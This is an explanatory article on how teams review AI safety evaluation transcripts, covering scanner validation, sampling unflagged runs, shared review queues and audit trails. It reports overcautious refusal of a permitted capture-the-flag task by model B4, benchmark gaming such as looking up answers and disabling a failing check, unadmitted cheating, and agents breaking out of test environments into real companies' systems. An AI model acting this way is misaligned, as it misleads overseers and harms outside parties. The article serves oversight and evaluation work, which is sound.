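# Human review of AI safety evaluations in teams: access control, shared queues and audit trails

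## What is reviewed, and why a team needs a procedure

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network, or tends to behave in ways its developers do not want, such as misreporting its progress. AI companies run these tests, usually before they release a model, and so do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and independent evaluators such as METR. Much of the testing now concerns agents, which are language models that run in a loop and use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, until they finish their task or use up their budget.

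Every run leaves a transcript, the full record of the instructions, the model's outputs, any recorded reasoning, the tool calls and the tool results. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) call this record a "log" and include timestamps, token counts and error codes. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) would also keep the grader's input, rubric and decision, because a faulty grader can give good work a failing score.

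A human reviewer reads all or part of a transcript and records a finding, which is a judgement, with reasons, about whether the behaviour in question is present. Reviewers often use a scanner, an automatic check that uses text search or a language model to label transcripts for a stated feature. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes scanners for refusals, signs that a model has recognised a test, and calls to unavailable tools.

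Reviewers cannot read everything that agents produce. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a single run in which an agent had to research and write a machine-learning paper. The agent launched helper agents 79 times, and together they produced almost 13 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading all of it would take about 650 hours, or sixteen working weeks.

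Scanners reduce the work of human review but don't replace it. Pilditch and colleagues had a language model label each of the main agent's 580 outputs by research activity five times, and the five labels matched for about 82% of outputs. They point out that consistent labels may still be wrong, and that checking them requires an outside standard, usually the judgement of human experts. So a few people have to judge a large amount of material, most of which they will never read. If they choose what to read arbitrarily, or each define the behaviour differently, nobody can later tell what the result is based on.

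### Where the work comes from

Evaluation runs are the most orderly source of review work. The tasks are fixed, each attempt usually has a score, and the reviewer mainly checks whether the score means what it appears to mean. Red-team sessions are less structured, because the tester tries to provoke harmful behaviour and changes approach as the model responds. There may be no score, and a reviewer cannot judge the exchange without knowing what the tester was trying to do.

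Flagged user conversations involve members of the public, and a decision about one can affect people well beyond the test lab. OpenAI described one such case in a letter to a Canadian minister. In June 2025 its automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policies and whether to refer the account to law enforcement. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it did not see credible and imminent planning. The account belonged to the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in British Columbia. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes referral criteria flexible enough to cover a user who never states a target, method or time, with mental health and behavioural experts helping on difficult cases.

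An incident investigation starts from a known or suspected problem and works backwards through old records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic began searching its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July 2026 and halted all of them the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, and on 27 July it notified those affected. The incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500.

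That quick first search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The set contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including everything from its Frontier Red Team. A first scan looked for traces of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents, seven runs in all, and nothing else as severe. The result is reassuring, but it depends on what the two scans could recognise.

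### Why scores are not enough

The main result reported from an evaluation is usually a pass rate, the share of tasks or attempts in which the system succeeded. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* gives four reasons to interpret pass rates cautiously: they do not explain failures, they can hide differences in safety between systems with similar scores, better tools or prompts might have raised them, and software bugs might have lowered them.

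The Institute had learned some of this from its own results. UK AISI ran agents built on nine models through 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which are cybersecurity exercises in which the solver looks for a hidden string of text called the flag. Each agent attempted each task ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right flag, overfilled the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens. Agents could submit unlimited guesses. The models came from two developers, called A and B in the study, and the newest model from each solved 55% of the tasks at least once. All nine models came out between February 2024 and May 2025, so the method is now more useful than the scores, which are mostly of historical interest.

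The researchers began by reading a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks and noting whatever looked like a bug or a sign of untapped ability. One model, B4, kept refusing, and it put its refusals into the tool meant for submitting flags. The sample was too small to show how common this was, so the researchers ran simple counts over the whole set. About 30% of B4's transcripts ran to some 800 messages. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were some version of an apology and a refusal, though the length alone might have looked like persistence. B4 had called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. A keyword search also found a stock refusal sentence in 30% of its transcripts.

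The study concluded that B4 had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. This undercut what the Institute could claim about the model, since a failure no longer meant that B4 was unable to solve the task. B4 might have scored much higher had it tried; the data do not show by how much. In a safety test that is the worse direction in which to be wrong, because the score understates a dangerous ability. (The Institute's shorter summary gives 10% as its refusal figure and omits the 30% for B4, so the full study is the better guide.)

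B4's behaviour was easy to classify. Other models started the task, then declared it impossible or asked the user for help. Whether that counts as refusing, giving up or failing is a matter of judgement, and the researchers admitted that their manual review needed a tighter protocol. They wanted reviewers to record whether each feature was present, note its frequency in a standard way, and sample in a way that put statistical bounds on how common it was. They also had no settled definition of "issue". It could mean anything that affects a claim about the model's capability, or a failure that would disappear with slightly more effort from the tester. Two careful reviewers using different definitions could record different findings from the same transcript.

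Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which the score was too high as well. Agents had found challenge solutions in online blogs or modified the evaluation code to report success. In their own study of an airline customer-service test, errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the reliability of leading agents to be understated by nearly 50%. Scores also hide differences that matter for safety. An agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of a code repository.

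Kirgis and colleagues argue that better tests would not remove the need to read logs, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut and some evidence does not show up in the outcome. For example, a model that reasons about deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considered deception. The second reason seems hard to get around, although it holds only where the logs capture the reasoning and the reasoning is informative. Kirgis and colleagues do not claim that reading logs is sufficient.

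### The path of one item

Suppose a team with a protocol reviews one of B4's 800-message attempts. When the run ends, software records the transcript, the model version, the tools and the limits in force. A random draw, or a rule that picks out attempts of unusual length, then puts the attempt into a shared queue, the common list from which reviewers draw work under fixed rules. The attempt is now an item, a unit of review work with the context a person needs to judge it. The context for this item has to explain what the submission tool is for, because otherwise a reviewer could mistake the refusals for wrong guesses.

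A reviewer with permission to read offensive cybersecurity material takes the item under a lease, a time-limited claim that returns it to the queue if she does not finish. She records that the model never engaged with the task. A colleague reads the same item without seeing her answer, a practice called blinding, which withholds information that could sway a judgement. He notices two genuine commands near the start and records an honest attempt that failed. An adjudicator, the person or committee that settles such disagreements, reads both sets of reasons and decides that two commands do not amount to an attempt. Somebody then has to act on the finding, perhaps by taking the attempt out of the pass rate, ordering a rerun and warning whoever is drafting the report on B4. The item goes into an archive with its audit trail, a time-stamped record of who viewed, decided or changed what, and why.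 Nobody can overwrite earlier entries in this record.

Many items need less than this. Dubois and colleagues think one careful reader is enough for an objective feature, such as whether a tool call succeeded. For subjective features, such as harmfulness, they want several raters who ideally don't know the scanner's output or the result the researcher expects.

| Step | Record it leaves | Section that covers it |
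|---|---|---|
| Capture | Transcript, with model version, task, tools and limits | Protecting the data under review |
| Selection | The rule or scanner result that picked the item, and the pool it came from | Choosing which transcripts people read |
| Assignment | Who claimed the item, when, and when the lease expires | Running a shared review queue; Roles, permissions and separation of duties |
| Judgement | Each reviewer's finding, with reasons and the messages it rests on | Double review and adjudication; Why reviewers miss things, and how to measure it |
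| Adjudication | The settled finding and its reasons, kept beside the original findings | Double review and adjudication |
| Action | Who decided what, when, and whom they told | Escalating, acting on and appealing a finding |
| Archive | The audit trail and the material it refers to | The audit trail; Access for outside reviewers |

A team can easily forget to record the pool of runs it searched. Anthropic first counted three incidents in the 141,006 runs it had searched, and the fourth turned up outside those runs. Pilditch and colleagues say a reproducible analysis must retain the selection of runs, the source transcripts, the settings, the analysis code, the stored results and, where available, the software and model versions.

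### Content moderation and clinical adjudication

Content moderation is the work of deciding whether material that people post, send or generate online breaks a platform's rules or the law. Software flags material, and human moderators make many of the decisions. The item is often small, such as an image that a person can take in at a glance, whereas a long agent transcript can take days to read. The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) describes a classifier for child sexual abuse material that scores images for human reviewers. In early testing it flagged 48% fewer images and still detected the same number of abusive ones. Moderators on a large platform also see real violations regularly, whereas someone looking for a rare behaviour in AI transcripts may read for weeks without seeing it. Where the law defines the forbidden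 material, moderators have a standard to apply, though this helps less when the item is a long conversation. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI staff met to review about ten cases and decide when to refer a user to law enforcement. Investigators reportedly pressed for far more than the 15 to 30 referrals the company typically made each year, and the legal team argued for users' privacy.

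In clinical endpoint adjudication, an independent committee of physicians decides which events reported in a medical trial count as endpoints, the outcomes the trial measures, such as a stroke or a death. The committee guards against bias. In the surgical trial described in *Impact of renin-angiotensin system inhibitors continuation versus discontinuation on outcome*, the treating clinicians know which patients stopped their medication, so a committee without that knowledge reviews every event. Each item is a case file on one patient's event, longer than an image and usually far shorter than an agent's transcript. Endpoints are not especially rare, because planners generally choose ones that will occur often enough to compare the groups. Under the protocol in *Study design and rationale of the Balloon-Expandable Cobalt Chromium SCUBA Stent*, cardiologists from outside the study begin the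 trial by setting the minimum data and the decision procedure for classifying an event. The adjudicators in *Sugammadex, neostigmine, and postoperative pulmonary complications* have a manual for escalating an uncertain diagnosis. Reviewers of AI transcripts often face questions that have no such agreed criteria. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that its models had attacked real companies because the models took the companies for part of a simulation. In September, after closer reading and further experiments on the same three incidents, Anthropic withdrew that account and attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

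## Choosing which transcripts people read

Before reviewers can apply agreed criteria, someone has to decide which transcripts they read. In most published methods, people read some raw transcripts to learn what is in them, run a scanner over the whole set, and check what it flags. A careful team also reads a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. This sample is tempting to skip because nearly everything in it will be dull, but without it the team has little idea how much the scanner missed.

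### The seven-step pipeline

Dubois and colleagues set out a seven-step procedure: define the purpose, prepare a database of logs, explore the logs, refine the question, develop a scanner, validate it, and use the results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government centre that evaluates AI models, says in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it contributed lessons from its own cheating detector to this procedure. So where the procedure and the detector agree, they partly reflect the same experience.

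How a team prepares the database limits what people can find in it. In the paper's worked example, Dubois and colleagues look for refusals in capture-the-flag tasks and keep only completed runs. That suits a study of refusals, but a team looking for dangerous actions would also want the crashed and interrupted runs, since an agent can do damage before its run stops.

People then read raw transcripts before anyone builds a scanner. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some in full and only the start and end of others, or about five turns on either side of a moment of interest. Reviewers can choose some transcripts at random, but should choose the rest from runs where problems are likely, such as those that came close to a message limit or succeeded in suspiciously few steps. Dubois and colleagues also suggest oversampling small but important categories. If 5% of conversations involve a mental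 health crisis, a purely random sample contains few of them.

This early reading is more likely to find common behaviours than rare ones. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers attempts by models to break the rules of cybersecurity tasks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 made such attempts in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. Someone who reads 30 of these runs at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one attempt. If a behaviour occurs in only one run in a thousand, the chance of finding it in 30 runs is 3%.

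After reading some transcripts, the team refines a loose question, such as "why did the agent fail?", into one it can answer from observable signals, and builds a scanner to find them. In the worked example, a keyword search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed refusals that models had phrased differently. The researchers replaced it with a language-model scanner with four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. They recommend adding an "other" category for unforeseen cases. They also recommend having the scanner cite the messages it relies on, because scanners sometimes report content that is not in the transcript.

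To validate the scanner, people label a set of transcripts and compare their labels with its output. Dubois and colleagues choose this set by stratified sampling, dividing the pool into groups and drawing from each so that small groups get enough readings. The groups might be passed and failed attempts, or confident and doubtful scanner results, and every category in the rubric should appear. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) picked 100 real coding sessions from a pool of 716 and spread the draw across code repositories, because a simple random draw would have taken about 30 from a single codebase. Their automatic judges also mark "tough calls", verdicts close to the boundary, which a team could sample as a separate group. A stratified sample doesn't keep the pool's proportions, so estimating an overall rate requires weighting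 each group by its true size.

Labellers should work blind, and researchers who check their own scanners should shuffle the transcripts, because position can affect ratings. If a scanner reports only positive detections, Dubois and colleagues recommend that people also review a sample of the non-detections.

The paper's own example is less strict. One researcher labelled the validation set, on the grounds that refusal is fairly objective. The scanner reached an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are real cases, with recall, the share of real cases that are flagged. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner model but gives this score for Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model the score belongs to. When the researchers reviewed the results, they noticed models that had abandoned a task after calling it unsolvable, and they widened the definition of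 indirect refusal to include this behaviour. The nearly perfect score had shown that the scanner and the labeller agreed, but the definition was still incomplete.

Dubois and colleagues used 25% of their dataset for validation and list the right size for a validation set as an open question. They also say that a team must validate again whenever it changes the scanner's model. Changing the rubric also requires new validation, which needs to include some fresh transcripts because the old ones have already shaped the rules.

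### CAISI's cheating detector

CAISI built a tool to search its old evaluation records for cheating. In their write-up of the project, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a tool that has three different language models grade each transcript. Each model receives a rubric of known ways to cheat on that test, with examples of what does and does not count and an "other" category. It also receives the original score and the intended solution, such as the official code fix or a written walkthrough. For every category that applies, the model returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. A separate flag marks cheating that led directly to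 a successful solution. The tool combines the three results, and CAISI reported the detections with an average confidence of 5 or more.

Averaging reduces the effect of an occasional mistake by one model, but it can also hide a transcript that only one model scores highly. If one model gives a transcript 9 and the other two give it 2, the average is 4.3 and the transcript isn't counted in the figures. CAISI found such disagreements useful while developing the rubric because they pointed to unclear rules. A team searching for something dangerous would do well to have a person read these transcripts.

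CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" scanners. CAISI had its models flag any internet search, or any successful solution that differed from the expected one, and people then read the results and tightened the rubric. Reviewers can remove false alarms more easily than they can notice a kind of cheating that was never flagged. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a narrower scanner in PaperBench, where a judge model looks for blacklisted web addresses in the logs and marks those attempts for review. This scanner would miss an agent that found the same material at an unlisted address.

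There were few confirmed cases. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, CAISI found four attempts that succeeded because the agent looked up the answer online, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software bugs, o3 twice copied from a newer version of the code. In five other tasks, o4-mini passed the tests without properly fixing the bug, in one case by disabling the failing check. Hamin and Edelman put these at 0.3%, 0.1% and 0.2% of the logs, respectively. The share was much higher, at 4.8%, on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where agents have to exploit a known vulnerability but several models crashed the server by other means.

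People reviewed every instance of successful cheating that CAISI reported, so false alarms should not have inflated the counts. CAISI does not say that people reviewed every failed attempt, and those were far more common. For example, every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded. CAISI presents the percentages as lower bounds because the tool may have missed cases, but it does not estimate how many.

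A search that misses a few cases may be good enough for checking test scores, since a handful of extra cases would barely change the pass rate. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that a safety analysis may need only a few confirmed incidents. Their example is a coding agent that deletes a database. Such deletions are rare, and people can easily tell a real one from a false alarm, so the team should design its search to miss as few as possible, even if that means more false alarms.

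### What a review item should contain

A reviewer needs enough material to judge a selected transcript without reconstructing the test. The parts below are based on the problems these teams ran into.

| Part | Contents | When the reviewer sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | The definition in force, its version number, and examples of what does and does not count | At once |
| Task | The agent's instructions and rules, the intended solution, and the automatic score | At once |
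| Excerpt | The messages to judge, clearly marked, with several turns of context on either side | At once |
| Full transcript | A link that opens at the excerpt | At once |
| Scanner's result | Its label, confidence, explanation and cited messages | After recording a first judgement |

Reviewers need the version number because definitions change during a project. In the refusal example, a reviewer using the first rubric could reasonably have put an agent that gave up on an "unsolvable" task in more than one category, but under the revised rubric this is an indirect refusal. Without the version number, nobody can tell whether two findings conflict or the definition changed between them.

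Reviewers need to know the intended solution, as one of CAISI's cases shows. GPT-4o was supposed to send a server a crafted request that exploited a known flaw and trapped it in an endless loop. Instead it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. The grader recorded a success, and a reviewer who did not know the intended method might well have agreed. The models in CAISI's detector had a similar difficulty and became much more reliable once they had the official walkthroughs.

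The rules that define cheating need the same care. CAISI had told agents on CVE-Bench not to look up more information about the vulnerability, but its staff thought downloading the target's source code was reasonable. A reviewer who followed the wording alone would have called that cheating. After CAISI rewrote its unclear instructions, the detector produced fewer false alarms.

An excerpt saves time but can mislead. Dubois and colleagues decided to scan whole transcripts for refusals because a model may refuse at first and then do the task anyway. An excerpt should also show exactly which part is being judged. The tests by Lim and Neo continue from a real coding session, so a divider marks where the test begins for the judge model. Without one, the judge could blame the model under test for something that happened in the original session.

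The scanner's explanation stays hidden at first because people tend to lean towards a machine's answer once they have seen it. It is worth showing afterwards, since the scanner may have cited a message that the reviewer overlooked. If she changes her mind, the record should keep both judgements. Common tools do not always make this order easy to follow. *Inspect Scout*, Meridian Labs' documentation for an open-source transcript scanner, describes how users can create and edit human labels directly in the view of the scan results. This is convenient, but a reviewer who labels there can see the answer she is supposed to be checking.

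The mix of items in the queue can also reveal which ones were flagged. If they all were, reviewers soon learn to expect a problem, so flagged and unflagged items should be mixed together and look alike. This is harder with excerpts, because a flagged item has an obvious one, the passage the scanner cited, and an unflagged item doesn't. One solution is to have a looser scanner pick the most suspicious passage from every transcript. But if people read only those passages, their findings provide little evidence about the rest of the transcripts.

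### Sampling what the scanner did not flag

Suppose a team has 10,000 transcripts. Its scanner flags 200, and people read all 200 and confirm 120 as real cases. Precision is 120 out of 200, or 60%. Recall is unknown because nobody has read the other 9,800 transcripts, which could contain no real cases or several hundred.

The team therefore reads 300 of the 9,800 at random and finds one case. That rate implies about 33 missed cases across all 9,800 transcripts. The scanner caught 120 of an estimated 153 cases, so its recall is about 79%.

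That figure depends on a single transcript. If the sample had contained no cases, the estimate would have been 100%, and with two cases it would have been 65%. An exact 95% interval for the number of missed cases in the whole pool runs from about one to 181. The upper limit corresponds to a rate of about 1.84%, at which a sample of 300 would contain one case or none only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit corresponds to the rate at which the sample would contain at least one case only 2.5% of the time. Recall could therefore be anywhere from about 40% to 99%.

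Reading more transcripts narrows the interval slowly. Ten cases in 3,000 transcripts would give the same estimate of 79%, with an interval of roughly 67% to 88%. At 20 minutes per transcript, the team would need 1,000 hours of reading instead of 100.

Often the sample contains no cases. The rule of three then puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of randomly chosen transcripts people read. If a behaviour occurs at rate *p*, the chance that all *n* transcripts lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For the team with 9,800 unflagged transcripts and 120 confirmed cases, finding nothing would mean the following:

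| Random unflagged transcripts read, no case found | Upper bound on the rate | Missed cases, at most | Recall, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 294 | 29% |
| 300 | 1% | 98 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 29 | 80% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 92% |

(These bounds are one-sided, so they are not directly comparable with the interval of 40% to 99%. The rule is also slightly pessimistic when the sample is a large part of the pool, as in the last row.)

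Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) carried out a small check of this kind in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*. They gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned wrong answers. A rule-based scanner flagged "quiet replacements", in which the model went on to use the right value without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. One reviewer had already looked at 90 runs, but that reviewer had chosen the runs, and the team had used them to revise the scanner's rules. Two other annotators then labelled 60 events without seeing the scanner's labels. Thirty came from the 1,020 events the scanner had flagged and 30 from the 2,148 it had not.

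The scanner had a precision of 87% and a recall of 50% by one annotator's labels, and 75% and 71% by the other's. The lower recall estimate was largely due to a disagreement over the definition. The annotator whose labels gave 50% had counted ten unflagged events as misses, but in eight of them the model had repeated the calculation, which the definition excludes. Without those eight, the estimate rises to 83%. Each unflagged event in that annotator's usable sample stood for about 90 in the full set, so a few doubtful labels had a very large effect. A team should have someone recheck every apparent miss before it pays for a larger sample.

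The team also has to draw its sample of unflagged transcripts from the evaluation logs, not the scanner's findings. According to UK AISI's *Scanners*, a scanner often returns a result only when it detects something, and the software stores the findings apart from the logs. Inspect Scout also lets a user finish a scan while ignoring errors. A transcript that the scanner failed to process would then have no flag, and the team should count it separately from those that the scanner processed and did not flag.

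### Claiming that a behaviour is absent

One confirmed case is enough to show that a model has done something, but a claim that it has not done it also covers the transcripts nobody read. For example, UK AISI staff review transcripts manually, and the institute says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model in its published capability evaluations has cheated successfully without being caught. AISI also tested its automatic monitor on examples of cheating that people had already found. This test takes little effort and can expose a bad monitor, but it measures recall only on the kinds of cheating that people know how to find. AISI therefore treats its rates of attempted cheating as lower bounds.

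It also found that models often cheated without first reasoning about it, and did not reliably admit it when asked. A scanner that searches only the recorded reasoning would therefore miss many cases. Reviewers who read the unflagged sample should look at what the agent did, even where its commentary seems innocent.

If reviewers read a sample of 300 from the 9,800 unflagged transcripts and find no missed cases, the 9,800 could still contain as many as 98, or 1%. That bound assumes that reviewers recognise every case they read. If they recognise only 70%, the 300 readings count as only 210, and the bound rises to 1.4%.

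The upper bound also assumes that the readings are independent. In one experiment by Adeniji and colleagues, an agent never used a faulty calculator value in 460 events, but those events came from at most 30 runs. The upper bound on the rate would be about 0.7% with 460 independent observations, but 10% with 30. Repeated attempts by one model at the same task aren't fully independent either, because they tend to succeed or fail in similar ways. A team can reduce this problem by sampling across many tasks and counting runs instead of events.

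Reading transcripts at random is very unlikely to find very rare behaviour. Anthropic's first search found break-ins to real systems in six of 141,006 runs. A random sample of 300 would have had about a 1.3% chance of including at least one of them. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read about 70,500 transcripts, half the pool, without finding a break-in to show that the rate was below six in 141,006. Only a targeted scan can realistically find such cases, so a team that reports there were none should state which runs it scanned, what it scanned them for, how many unflagged transcripts people read, and the highest rate consistent with what they read.

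## Running a shared review queue

After a team chooses its items, each one has to go to a reviewer, and some have to go to two. The team in the sampling example has 200 flagged and 300 unflagged transcripts to read, which will take about 167 hours at 20 minutes each. If six people share the work through a spreadsheet, two of them will eventually read the same row while another row goes unread. In a shared queue, software tracks the state of each item and allows only certain changes between states.

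| State | Meaning | Permitted moves |
|---|---|---|
| New | Nobody has judged the item and nobody is reading it | Leased |
| Leased | One reviewer is reading it and has until a set time to finish | Judged, when she records a finding; back to its previous state, if she skips it or runs out of time |
| Judged | A reviewer has recorded a finding, and the software checks what the rules require next | Closed; awaiting second review; in adjudication |
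| Awaiting second review | The rules call for another independent finding | Leased, but only to someone who has not judged it before |
| In adjudication | Two findings conflict, and an adjudicator is deciding | Closed |
| Closed | The finding stands and counts in the results | Reopened |
| Reopened | Someone with authority has given a reason to look again | Awaiting second review; in adjudication |

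Items cannot go directly from new to closed, so nobody can close unread items at the end of a project. If a transcript is corrupt, a reviewer records that as her finding and the item closes as usual. Anyone who wants to edit a closed item has to reopen it and give a reason, and the earlier finding stays on record. Teams will need to reopen items more often than they expect, because a revised rubric can change the right answer for items that closed weeks ago.

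### Handing out items

When a reviewer asks for work, the software picks an item and records her name and an expiry time on it in a single step, so a colleague who asks a moment later gets a different item.

The right lease length depends on how much review times vary. Suppose nine items in ten take 10 minutes and the tenth takes an hour. A 30-minute lease would expire in the middle of every hard item, and the next reviewer would have to start again. A 24-hour lease would avoid that, but an item abandoned on Monday morning would be unavailable to others until Tuesday. A short lease that renews automatically while the reviewer is active, up to a fixed limit, handles both cases. If a reviewer submits a finding after the lease has expired, the software should keep it and mark it as late. A colleague may already be reviewing the item, in which case the team can use the late finding as a second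 opinion.

When reviewers pick their own items from a list, the hard ones wait too long. Suppose 160 items arrive in a day, 144 easy ones that take 10 minutes each and 16 hard ones that take an hour each. Four people working eight hours each have 32 hours for 40 hours of work. If they do the easy items first, they finish all 144 and 8 of the hard ones, and the progress bar shows 95%. In random order, they would finish about 128 items, or 80%, including about 13 of the hard ones.

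If reviewers choose their own items, the eight leftovers are still there the next day, and eight more are added. A daily target for closed items makes this worse, since a reviewer can close six easy items in the time one hard item takes. Early results may also be misleading. A long run gives an agent more opportunities to misbehave, so the long transcripts that reviewers put off could well contain the most problems.

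The software should therefore choose the item, though reviewers still need a way to decline one. A reviewer may not know the programming language, may have written the task herself, or may have read enough disturbing material for one day. She gives a reason, and the software counts the skip. After two skips or expired leases, the item could go to a named lead instead of back into the pool. (Two is a sensible starting point, not a research finding.)

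Routing items by expertise prevents many skips. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes automatically routing posts to moderators with the right subject knowledge and language. A team reviewing AI transcripts could tag items by subject, such as network intrusion or biology, and match the tags to reviewers' skills. It should use few tags, because each extra one divides the reviewers into smaller groups, and one group can be idle while another is overwhelmed. Specialists can review general items when they run out of their own.

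### Deciding what comes first

Reviewing items in the order they arrive works well when the items are much alike, but Meta found it unsuitable for social media posts. *How We Review Content* (2020) describes how Meta replaced chronological order with a ranking that put the most harmful content first. In a later account, Meta explains that moderators used to spend the vast majority of their time on posts users reported, and often on minor or plainly harmless ones.

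Meta's ranking has three main factors: how likely the content is to lead to harm, online or offline (severity), how quickly people are sharing it (virality), and how likely it is to break the rules. Meta's description gives no weights, so an outsider can't work out how a severe post that few people have seen would rank against a milder one that is spreading fast.

Severity applies easily to AI evaluations. A transcript with signs that an agent has reached a real company's network should come before one with a possible refusal. A transcript in an archive doesn't spread, so the nearest equivalent to virality is whether harm could continue while the item waits, for example because the agent is still running or the public is already using the model. An upcoming release decision also makes an item more urgent.

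Likelihood is harder to use, because putting the scanner's most confident detections first finds the most cases soonest but leaves the doubtful items until last, and a human reviewer is most likely to change the answer on those. The random sample of unflagged transcripts would come last on every factor, so a busy team that followed a strict ranking would never reach it. The team should reserve a share of its reviewing for this sample, perhaps one item in five.

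A shared queue can also raise an item's priority the longer the item waits, so that nothing stays at the bottom forever. In 2022, the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, dealt with a case in which two moderators had mistakenly removed a post. Meta's systems placed the post in a priority queue for another review, but nobody reviewed it because other posts had higher scores and there were too few reviewers.

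### Meta's cross-check queues

The same shortage affected a much larger programme called cross-check, which gives some posts extra human review before Meta removes them. Meta explained in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) that the programme is meant to prevent over-enforcement, the removal of posts that break no rule. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, describes the review queue's problems in unusual detail.

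Cross-check had two queues. One guaranteed extra review for posts from accounts on Meta's lists, such as those of governments, news organisations and business partners. These posts could go through up to five reviews and stayed online throughout. For the other queue, an algorithm chose and ranked posts from any user. Regional teams handled both queues but had to review the listed accounts' posts first.

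For the listed accounts, Meta aimed to complete the regional review in 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity. Final decisions took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for Afghanistan and Syria, and the longest wait was 222 days. Meta told the Board that it had never intended to run a constant backlog and that the delayed posts were probably of low severity. The Board pointed out that some were not, such as a famous footballer's post of another person's intimate images, shared without consent. That post had 56 million views before Meta removed it, and Meta attributed the delay to a backlog.

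Posts in the open queue didn't wait as long, because they timed out after two to four days. If nobody had reviewed a post by then, Meta applied the original decision, which usually meant removing it. Yet when reviewers did read posts from this queue, they found that most broke no rule, and they reversed about 80% of the original decisions in February 2022 and about 70% that spring. For listed accounts, the reversal rate varied between 30% and 90%. So the guaranteed queue was taking reviewers away from posts on which they consistently reversed most decisions. A reversal is not necessarily correct, however, and the Board saw no evidence that Meta checked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

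An evaluation team could easily repeat this mistake. If every item from one project or one senior colleague is guaranteed a review, those items use up the reviewers' time, and the rest time out and close by default. The records should at least label the items that timed out, because otherwise they look the same as items that somebody read.

The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to carry out 11 in full and 15 in part, said it would assess one, and declined five. It promised to set time limits for reviews, plan for sudden surges, clear the backlog for listed accounts, and periodically examine the slowest cases. Meta said it already removed some extremely severe content while the post awaited review, and would look for further options. It declined a proposal to publish how many views rule-breaking posts had collected while they waited.

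The following year, the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* relayed Meta's statement that it had cleared the backlogs for listed accounts. For 90% of the jobs created in the first half of 2023, resolution time was 96% lower than in the second half of 2022. This is a large improvement, but the figure is Meta's own and leaves out a tenth of the jobs, which would presumably include a post that waited 222 days.

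Meta also has a system, Dynamic Multi Review, that changes how many reviews a post needs based on factors such as its views and potential for harm. Turner (2025) reports in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta invested more in the system after asking the Board how to extend cross-check to more users. When reviewers are scarce, it makes sense to use second reviews where an error would do the most damage.

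### How many reviewers a queue needs

The Board's main criticism of cross-check's capacity was that more posts qualified for review than Meta had people to read. A team can check for this before it opens a queue. Little's law gives the relation between the length of a queue and the time items spend in it:

*L* = *λW*

Here *L* is the average number of open items, *λ* is the average number that arrive per hour, and *W* is the average time an item stays open. If 20 items arrive per hour and 300 are open on average, an item stays open for 15 hours on average. The law holds for any mix of review times and any order in which reviewers take items, as long as the queue is not growing steadily.

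A priority rule does not change the average wait if urgent items take as long to review as the others, because moving them forward makes other items wait longer. Teams should track the number of open items and the age of the oldest, as well as the average time for closed items. That average excludes unfinished items, however long they have been waiting.

The number of reviewers needed depends on the load, which is the arrival rate multiplied by the average review time. Twenty items an hour at 15 minutes each is a load of five, enough to keep five reviewers busy all the time. Five reviewers would still not be enough, because items arrive irregularly and time lost in a quiet spell can't be recovered in the next rush.

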